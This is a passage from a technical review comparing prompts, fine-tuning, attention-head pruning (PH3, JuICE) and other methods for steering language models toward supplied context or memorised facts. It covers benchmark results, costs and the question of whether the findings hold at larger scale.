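Prompts can also make models easier to distract. Most of the prompt's drop in average score on irrelevant CounterFact texts came from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, whose score fell from 84.5 to 35.3. PH3 lowered that model's score less, to 54.1.

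Fine-tuning made models better at ignoring irrelevant passages in Natural Questions, but it made the two instruction-tuned models worse on conflicting passages. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct fell from 65.0 to 52.7 and the 1.5B version from 62.8 to 45.6. The drops were larger on DRUID's conflicting evidence, from 57.1 to 13.2 for the 7B model and from 70.3 to 14.5 for the 1.5B model. There, the 7B model largely stopped abstaining and gave the fact-checkers' verdict in 65.0% of cases, up from 28.3%, even though the evidence seldom settled the claim.

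### How good was the original prompt?

Hagström and colleagues suggest that CounterFact's bare default prompt inflated the gains of other techniques, and these results fit that explanation. Neither prompt tuning nor PH3 gave similar gains on Natural Questions and DRUID, which had fuller default prompts.

The two tests of Pythia-6.9B show how much the choice of prompt matters. With the single instruction that Jin and colleagues used, the model followed the text on 63.7% of sentences about capitals, compared with 81.7% with PH3. On CounterFact, which is also mostly about capitals, it reached 99.6% with a prompt that ChatGPT wrote and Hagström and colleagues selected, compared with 89.7% with PH3. The questions and scoring differ a little, but the reversal suggests that PH3's lead in the earlier test depended on a weak prompt.

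It is debatable whether CUB gives prompts an unfair advantage. CUB uses prompts written separately for each dataset, with suitable instructions and examples, but ranks PH3's heads only on CounterFact. That favours prompts on Natural Questions and DRUID, but it cannot explain why PH3 does worse than prompts on CounterFact, where its heads were ranked. PH3 was also tried with many settings, since the selected ones include ten different list lengths and several rules for heads that rank highly as both memory and context heads.

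The tuning goal may matter more than the number of options. The general rule in CUB was to choose the setting with the best average over supporting, conflicting and irrelevant texts. For PH3's context mode, however, Hagström and colleagues seem to have chosen settings for higher context use. In GPT-2 XL, for example, they selected a setting that lowered the CounterFact average from 92.5 to 81.4. If they did tune for context use, they selected prompts partly for resisting distraction but didn't select PH3 settings for it, which would exaggerate the prompt's advantage on irrelevant texts.

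The same rule put prompts at a disadvantage on DRUID. Irrelevant texts make up a third of the validation data but only 0.4% of the test data. For Qwen2.5 7B, the tuned prompt raised the score on irrelevant evidence from 41.2 to 58.8 but lowered it on conflicting evidence from 23.6 to 13.8. The loss outweighs the gain on the test set, where conflicting evidence is far more common than irrelevant evidence.

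### Which combinations are hard to beat?

Hagström and colleagues also looked for the best compromises between following relevant texts and ignoring irrelevant ones. They defined faithfulness as the average score on supporting and conflicting texts, and robustness as the score on irrelevant texts. A model-method pair is on the Pareto frontier if no other pair is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

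| Dataset | Model | Method | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5 32B | Tuned prompt | 100.0 | 80.7 |
| | Pythia 6.9B | Tuned prompt | 99.8 | 86.1 |
| | Pythia 6.9B | Fine-tuning | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| | Pythia 6.9B | None | 78.3 | 91.5 |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | Multi-agent | 61.6 | 99.9 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Multi-agent | 60.3 | 100.0 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 32B | Fine-tuning | 74.2 | 46.3 |
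| | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | ACD | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | ACD | 65.9 | 57.6 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Multi-agent | 59.1 | 73.3 |
| DRUID | Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Multi-agent | 74.3 | 94.1 |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | COIECD | 46.3 | 100.0 |

In the multi-agent method, the model first classifies the text as relevant or irrelevant. If the text is irrelevant, the model answers without it. Otherwise, the model answers from the text, checks the answer and revises it if necessary. ACD is a form of contrastive decoding designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant texts.

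PH3 does not appear in the table, but Hagström and colleagues did not run it on the 32B models, which account for half of the entries. If we compare only their scores for models with up to 7 billion parameters, PH3 is still absent from the frontier on CounterFact and Natural Questions. On DRUID, its context mode would supply two entries, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (70.8 for faithfulness and 70.6 for robustness) and the 1.5B version (62.9 and 94.1). These are weak wins because the robustness score is based on about 17 texts, and the 7B entry beats the unmodified model's robustness by a single answer.

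### Methods that also train the model

Newer methods combine training with knowledge of the model's internals. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, act on feed-forward blocks instead of attention heads, because earlier research identified those blocks as the main store of memorised facts. Their method has three steps:

1. For each feed-forward block, compare the share of active neurons in answers that contradict the supplied evidence with the share in answers that agree with it.
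2. Switch off the eight blocks with the largest excess of activity in contradictory answers.
3. Fine-tune the altered model on 32,580 questions with documents.

Half of the training loss rewards correct answers. The other half is

$$\big[\gamma-\log P(a\mid q,c)+\log P(a\mid q)\big]_{+},$$

where $a$ is the correct answer, $q$ the question and $c$ the document, and the brackets replace negative values with zero. The loss disappears once the document makes the correct answer sufficiently more likely, by a margin of $\gamma$ in log-probability. A model can achieve this by using the document better, but also by forgetting the answer when there is no document.

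Huang and colleagues tested LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on two benchmarks. CoFaithfulQA contains questions that the model answers wrongly from memory but the document answers correctly, and ConFiQA contains documents with false statements. The table shows context recall averaged over each benchmark's subsets. Context recall measures how well responses match the answer in the document.

| Method | CoFaithfulQA | ConFiQA |
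|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 15.2 |
| Prompt that attributes the text to "Bob" | 55.6 | 31.5 |
| COIECD | 62.8 | 60.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| KAFT | 69.2 | 71.0 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 69.8 |

Training clearly beat the fixed prompt and contrastive decoding here, but ParamMute was barely ahead of KAFT on CoFaithfulQA and behind it on ConFiQA. The CoFaithfulQA comparison also favours ParamMute, since Huang and colleagues used data from that benchmark to choose the blocks.

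Switching off the blocks barely raised context recall on CoFaithfulQA, from 69.47 with training alone to 69.54. It mainly reduced memory recall, the tendency to give the memorised answer, from 7.01 to 6.18. When Huang and colleagues switched off attention blocks instead and trained the model in the same way, context recall was 68.35. That result doesn't settle whether pruning selected heads would help, because a whole attention block contains both useful and harmful heads.

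The training also made the model extremely unlikely to produce the correct answer from memory. Without a document, the perplexity of that answer rose from 28 to a value too large to report. The model usually got these questions wrong anyway, so closed-book tests on facts it knew well would show whether the damage extends further.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes ProbeRAG, a method that tries to find conflicts before training the model to attend to them. GPT-4o splits the document into short statements, and a search step keeps those closest to the question. A small classifier, or probe, then uses the model's internal state for each statement to predict whether the statement conflicts with the model's memory. Special markers enclose the conflicting statements.

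The model then learns to pay more attention to the marked words. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to marked token $j$, fine-tuning minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}(1-\alpha_{ij}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attention target. Like a head intervention, this changes how the model attends to the text, but it does so by changing weights and only singles out statements that the probe has flagged.

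The results on ConFiQA's single-step questions were strong. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one. It also includes two other trained methods: Context-DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and CANOE, which uses reinforcement learning.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.0 | 64.2 |
| Best of three prompting methods | 74.7 | 69.2 |
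| CAD | 38.1 | 62.0 |
| COIECD | 60.1 | 73.6 |
| Context-DPO | 76.7 | 63.9 |
| CANOE | 77.7 | 86.5 |
| ParamMute | 73.2 | 83.7 |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 94.3 |

Preference training produced a gain of almost 28 points in Llama but none in Qwen. Prompts were also unreliable. The prompt that worked best for Llama on ConFiQA cut exact matches from 53.1% to 12.1% on FaithEval, where the conflicts involve reasoning, while ProbeRAG raised them to 64.4%.

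These comparisons show that training can achieve large gains in models of about 8 billion parameters, but neither includes PH3 or JuICE, so they don't show how much better training is than a head intervention on the same questions.

### Cost and access

| Method | Work before use | Extra work per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Try several wordings | A few more words to read | Ordinary use of the model |
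| CAD | Choose $\alpha$ | A second run for each word | Probabilities for possible next words |
| Fine-tuning | Train on thousands of examples | None | Weights |
| PH3 | Score every head, then tune | None | Internal activations |
| JuICE | Test scaled versions of every head, then tune | A second run for each word | Internal activations |
| ProbeRAG | Train the probe and the model | Split, filter and check the document | Weights and internal activations |

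PH3 requires no training, but finding the heads can still take a lot of computation. Scoring LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 heads on 100 prompts would take more than 100,000 runs. ParamMute's training processed about 67,000 examples, counting repeats, although each one took more computation than a run because training also needs a backward pass. Hagström and colleagues rate the resources needed for tuning as high for both PH3 and fine-tuning.

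After this initial work, PH3 takes no more compute to run than the original model, which is an advantage over contrastive decoding and JuICE in a system that handles many requests. However, people who use a commercial model through an online interface can still use a prompt, but they normally can't change the model's heads.

### When pruning heads might be worthwhile

Pruning is easy to reverse, but so is LoRA fine-tuning, and a prompt is even easier to change. Restoring the pruned heads brings back the original model exactly, and an operator could switch them on or off for each request. Hagström et al. and Huang et al. both fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights that an operator can also remove.

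PH3's ability to steer models toward either context or memory is more distinctive. Jin and colleagues also tried telling the models to answer from memory and ignore the context. On single sentences about capitals, this instruction lowered memory use in all eight models, from an average of 49.7% to 20.8%, while PH3 raised the average to 93.7%. The instruction raised LLaMA2-7B's memory use on the other four datasets, but PH3 raised it further on each. If the whole document is unwanted, removing it is simpler. PH3's memory mode would be more useful when a document must stay in the prompt but the model should distrust some of its claims.

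The main argument for pruning heads to improve context faithfulness is that it can provide gains beyond those from a prompt. In the recall test on retrieved passages, PH3 and the prompt together scored 3.7 points higher than the prompt alone. CUB provides less support for this argument, since PH3 brought no consistent benefit on Natural Questions and DRUID, where the default prompts already included instructions. CUB did not test PH3 together with the tuned prompts.

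## Do the results hold in larger and newer models?

Nobody appears to have published a test of PH3 or JuICE on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Below that size, searching for heads again has worked in most models, but PH3 did poorly in one of the two instruction-tuned models tested. In larger models, a good prompt fixes most one-sentence conflicts but does little for conflicts in Wikipedia passages.

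### The models tested so far

| Work | Models | Billions of parameters | Why the researchers changed heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, Pythia | 1.4 to 2.8 | To favour text or memory |
| Jin and colleagues, 2024 (PH3) | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, OPT, Pythia, LLaMA2 | 1.3 to 13 | To favour text or memory |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 (JuICE) | Gemma, LLaMA2, Llama 3, Phi-2, StableLM 2, OLMo | 1.6 to 8 | To favour text or memory |
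| Hagström and colleagues, 2025 (PH3) | GPT-2 XL, Pythia, Qwen2.5 | 1.5 to 7 | To favour text or memory |
| Zheng and Shi, 2026 | Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | 7 to 8 | To resist distraction by the text |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 (RHIO) | Llama-2-Chat | 7 to 70 | To make answers less faithful |

The original PH3 and JuICE studies used base models, which continue text. Most people use instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests. The evidence on PH3 in instruction-tuned models comes from two small versions of Qwen2.5, a model family that came out in 2024, nearly two years before Hagström and colleagues presented CUB at a conference in July 2026.

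Pham and colleagues, who studied contradictions between two memorised facts, tested JuICE on four models, including the slightly newer Qwen3-4B. JuICE changed the fewest answers about fictional people in Qwen3-4B and the most in OPT-2.7B, a model from 2022. Four models are too few to tell whether age, design or something else explains the difference.

A few heads can still strongly affect faithfulness at 70 billion parameters, the largest model size in the table. When Huang and colleagues masked 100 retrieval heads in Llama-2-70B-Chat, its average faithfulness score fell from 86.4 to 51.5. When they masked 100 randomly chosen other heads instead, the score was 88.2. In the 7-billion-parameter version, masking 100 retrieval heads lowered the score from 80.1 to 35.9, but 100 heads are about 10% of that model's heads and about 2% of the larger model's. The experiment removed heads that help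 a model read the context, so it doesn't show that removing memory heads would make a 70B model more faithful.

Using retrieval heads in practice also helped less at that size. Gema and colleagues' DeCoRe method, which contrasts a model with a damaged copy, improved summaries much less in the 70B version of Llama 3 than in the 8B version, though the larger model started from a higher score.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) steers features instead of attention heads. Features are patterns in a model's internal state that a separate network has learned to identify. On one dataset, the method used eight features in Gemma-2-9B and ten in Llama-3-8B. Settings chosen on two simple datasets also improved faithfulness on FaithEval, whose false passages are more complex. The models are no larger than those in the PH3 study.

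### A new search or the same heads?

Jin and colleagues say that PH3 generalises across models, meaning that the procedure worked in all eight models when they searched for heads in each one. They did not take the heads found in one model and prune the same positions in another.

A list of head positions from one model would usually be meaningless in another. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads and LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers of 32, so many positions in one don't exist in the other. OPT-2.7B, Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA2-7B share the same layout, but their developers trained them separately, so there is no reason to expect head 7 of layer 15 to have the same function in all three.

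A base model and its instruction-tuned version are better candidates for transfer, because the second starts from the weights of the first. Hagström and colleagues searched each version separately, so their lists can be roughly compared. On CounterFact, their search selected 7 memory heads in the base Qwen2.5 7B and 13 in the instruction-tuned version. Only one head is on both lists, which is about what chance would produce among the 112 positions the numbering covers.

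But six of the seven appear in a longer list for the instruction-tuned model, which combines its top 17 memory heads and top 17 context heads into 30 entries. Chance would produce about two matches. Two of the six rank in the instruction-tuned model's top five for both roles, and the list of 13 excludes heads that have both. Instruction tuning may therefore keep heads in the same positions influential while changing what they do, although the two versions also received different prompts. Anyone who switches from a base model to its instruction-tuned version will probably need to search for heads again.

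### Does PH3 weaken as models grow?

The original PH3 study includes two sizes for three of its model families. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model followed a single false sentence about a capital, before and after pruning.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OPT (1.3B and 2.7B) | 59.5 → 97.0 | 59.8 → 97.8 |
| Pythia (6.9B and 12B) | 46.6 → 81.7 | 40.3 → 76.1 |
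| LLaMA2 (7B and 13B) | 53.7 → 97.4 | 39.4 → 92.1 |

The larger Pythia and LLaMA2 models relied more on memory than the smaller ones and still followed the text less often than they did after pruning. But pruning helped the larger model in every pair at least as much as the smaller one. The sizes in each pair differ only by a factor of about two, so this is weak evidence about models ten times larger.

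Work on activation steering, a different intervention that shifts a model's internal state in a chosen direction, suggests that the answer depends on which facts are tested. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) examined conflicts in question answering and code generation and found that larger models kept more closely to what they had memorised. Larger models were also harder to steer on world capitals. On Olympic winners, which are less common in training data, steering could move larger models toward the text more effectively. If head pruning behaves the same way, results on capitals would understate what it could do for obscure facts in large models.

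### Instruction tuning

The four Qwen2.5 models that Hagström and colleagues used with PH3 allow a direct comparison. These are the percentages of conflicting CounterFact sentences that each model followed:

| Model | Unmodified | PH3 | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.1 | 99.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 31.7 | 42.5 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 | 96.3 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 25.9 | 84.0 | 98.6 |

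PH3 achieved 98% of the possible gain in the 1.5B base model but only 16% in its instruction-tuned version. At 7B, it achieved 94% in the base model and 78% in the instruction-tuned one. After pruning, the 1.5B Instruct model still gave the true answer for 35.9% of the conflicting sentences, down from 54.5%. A prompt raised its use of the text to 94.2%, so the model could follow these sentences, and PH3 had either failed to find the right heads or removed too few of them.

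Hagström and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes models more critical of unreliable information, whereas base models just continue the text. The prompts may also have contributed, because the base models received only the sentence to complete, while the instruction-tuned models received a chat message asking them to complete it with the next word.

Instruction tuning had the opposite effect on DRUID's conflicting evidence, where the expected answer is usually "None". Without any intervention, both instruction-tuned models scored far higher than their base versions. PH3's two large gains both came from the base models, where pruning may have made the models more likely to abstain, as instruction tuning already does.

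### What larger models still get wrong

CUB also includes five models that either have at least 32 billion parameters or are of undisclosed size. Hagström and colleagues tuned prompts for these models but did not run PH3 on any of them. The table shows CounterFact scores before and after that tuning.

| Model | Conflicting sentence | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77.6 → 100.0 | 77.2 → 80.7 |
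| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 4.9 → 95.3 | 92.6 → 69.1 |
| Command A (111B) | 100.0 → 92.8 | 4.1 → 48.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6 → 100.0 | 92.4 → 78.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7 → 95.6 | 96.0 → 94.0 |

Hagström and colleagues report that larger unmodified models generally do worse on CounterFact, and suggest that they rely more on memorized facts. The pattern is clear only in the instruction-tuned Qwen models, which followed fewer conflicting sentences with each increase in size. Among the base Qwen models, the 32B model followed the most. Across all the Qwen models, the correlation between size and the score on conflicting sentences was −0.01.

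Whatever the cause, a prompt nearly removes the problem, leaving at most seven points for a head intervention to gain on conflicting sentences. A head intervention could gain more on irrelevant sentences, where the prompt lowered Qwen2.5 32B Instruct's score by more than 23 points, but PH3's context mode made that kind of error more common in smaller models.

Wikipedia passages give a different result. The next table shows how often models followed Natural Questions passages that supported the true answer, and how often they followed passages in which Hagström and colleagues had replaced that answer.

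| Model | Supporting passage | Conflicting passage | Gap | Conflicting passage, tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models up to 7B | 59.6 | 52.7 | 6.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77.3 | 66.7 | 10.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 81.4 | 59.9 | 21.5 | 59.9 |
| Command A | 79.2 | 62.7 | 16.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 54.7 | 25.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.2 | 54.2 | 30.0 | 49.2 |

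The larger models extract the right answer from a true passage much more reliably than the small models, but several do hardly better when the passage contains an altered answer. GPT-4.1 gave the true answer instead of the altered one in about 25% of cases, compared with an average of 13% for the six small models. Conflict with memory is therefore a bigger part of the problem in these larger models.

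Prompt tuning did not close the gap. It kept the original prompt for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct and Command A, and for both GPT-4.1 models it selected one that made them follow altered passages less often. Tuning selected prompts by their average performance across supporting, conflicting and irrelevant texts, so a prompt chosen only for faithfulness might have done better.

Some of the gap may also arise because stronger models are more likely to detect inconsistencies in the edited passages. Replacing one date or name can leave other details that still fit the original answer. Testing models on passages rewritten to support the false answer throughout would show how much of the gap comes from memory alone.

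A head intervention could still be useful here in a large model. PH3 did not improve results on altered Wikipedia passages in smaller models, but those models had a gap of only seven points to close. Fine-tuning results suggest that training can reduce the larger gap. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B Instruct cut true answers to altered passages from 28.6% to 13.3% and raised the share that followed the text from 59.9% to 64.9%, but it also lowered the score on supporting passages from 81.4% to 71.6%. A head intervention would be worth having if it achieved the same gain with a smaller loss.

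### Heads that share keys and values

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, which complicates the idea of a single head. In the original design, every head has its own queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine where the head looks, and the values hold what it copies. With grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. If query head $i$ belongs to group $g$, its output is

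$$\mathbf{H}_i=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{Q}_i\mathbf{K}_g^{\top}}{\sqrt{F}}\right)\mathbf{V}_g,$$

where $F$ is the length of each query and key vector. The design saves memory because a model has to store keys and values for every token it has read. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, has 28 query heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values. Models can tolerate a good deal of sharing. *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024) describes a way to convert an existing model to this design, which removed up to 87.5% of the key and value heads in LLaMA2-7B with an acceptable loss of performance.

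The lists of heads that Hagström and colleagues published for PH3 suggest that they did not prune individual query heads in Qwen2.5. The head numbers run only from 0 to 3 in the 7B models and from 0 to 1 in the 1.5B models, which have two sets of keys and values per layer. One list for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct contains 30 heads, too many for this narrow range to be a coincidence. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia, which don't share keys and values between query heads, the numbers run up to 24 and 31, respectively.

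The most likely explanation is that each number stands for a whole group, but this is an inference from the numbering, which the paper does not explain. If this is right, pruning seven "heads" in Qwen2.5 7B removed 49 of its 784 query heads, or about 6%, and the 13 "heads" in the instruction-tuned version would be 91 query heads, or about 12%. The search may instead have covered only the first four query heads in each layer, leaving out six of every seven. Either way, CUB does not show what effect PH3 would have in Qwen2.5 if heads could be selected individually from the full set.

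Pruning whole groups could also do more damage, because one group may contain both memory heads and context heads. This might have contributed to Qwen2.5 7B's collapse on the test with irrelevant sentences. It cannot fully explain such losses, because GPT-2 XL, which has no shared keys or values, also did much worse on that test after pruning.

Researchers can still prune individual query heads in models with grouped-query attention, because each query head produces its own output. Zheng and Shi selected individual query heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which also uses this design. But some older methods need a small change. Yu and colleagues rescaled a head by multiplying its value vectors, which in a grouped model would rescale every head in the group. Multiplying the head's output instead would rescale only that head.

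### Access, cost and other designs

Only the developer of a closed model can prune its heads. Hagström and colleagues used GPT-4.1 through an online interface that did not even provide the output scores they needed for a finer measure of context use. Only the developer can apply methods that steer internal activations, too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose one such method in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, for supplied texts that contradict one another. They found that models given such texts tend to favour the evidence that comes first.

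Some open-weight models weren't tested either. Hagström and colleagues ran PH3 only on models with up to 7 billion parameters, so they didn't test it on Qwen2.5 32B. They don't give a specific reason, though the 32B model needed four GPUs and the 7B model needed one. They also left out the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 because they considered them too large for most academic groups.

The search takes more computation in larger models. Llama-2-70B has 5,120 heads, five times as many as LLaMA2-7B, and each run takes about ten times as much computation, so path patching with the same prompts would take about 50 times as much. With 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it would process about 10 million tokens, which is very little compared with training such a model. The computation needed is not a serious obstacle for a company that already runs large models.

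Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them. The attention heads work as usual, so PH3 and JuICE could run without major changes. But removing a head changes the input to later routers, which could then send a token to different experts. There appear to be no published tests of how often this happens or whether it affects faithfulness.

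Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are also missing from these tests. Hagström and colleagues excluded them to keep the models comparable and compatible with the techniques in CUB. A score based on the first token would measure how the reasoning begins rather than the final answer. Pruning would also affect every step of the reasoning, and Gema and colleagues found that masking many heads did more harm when a model reasoned in writing than when it answered directly.
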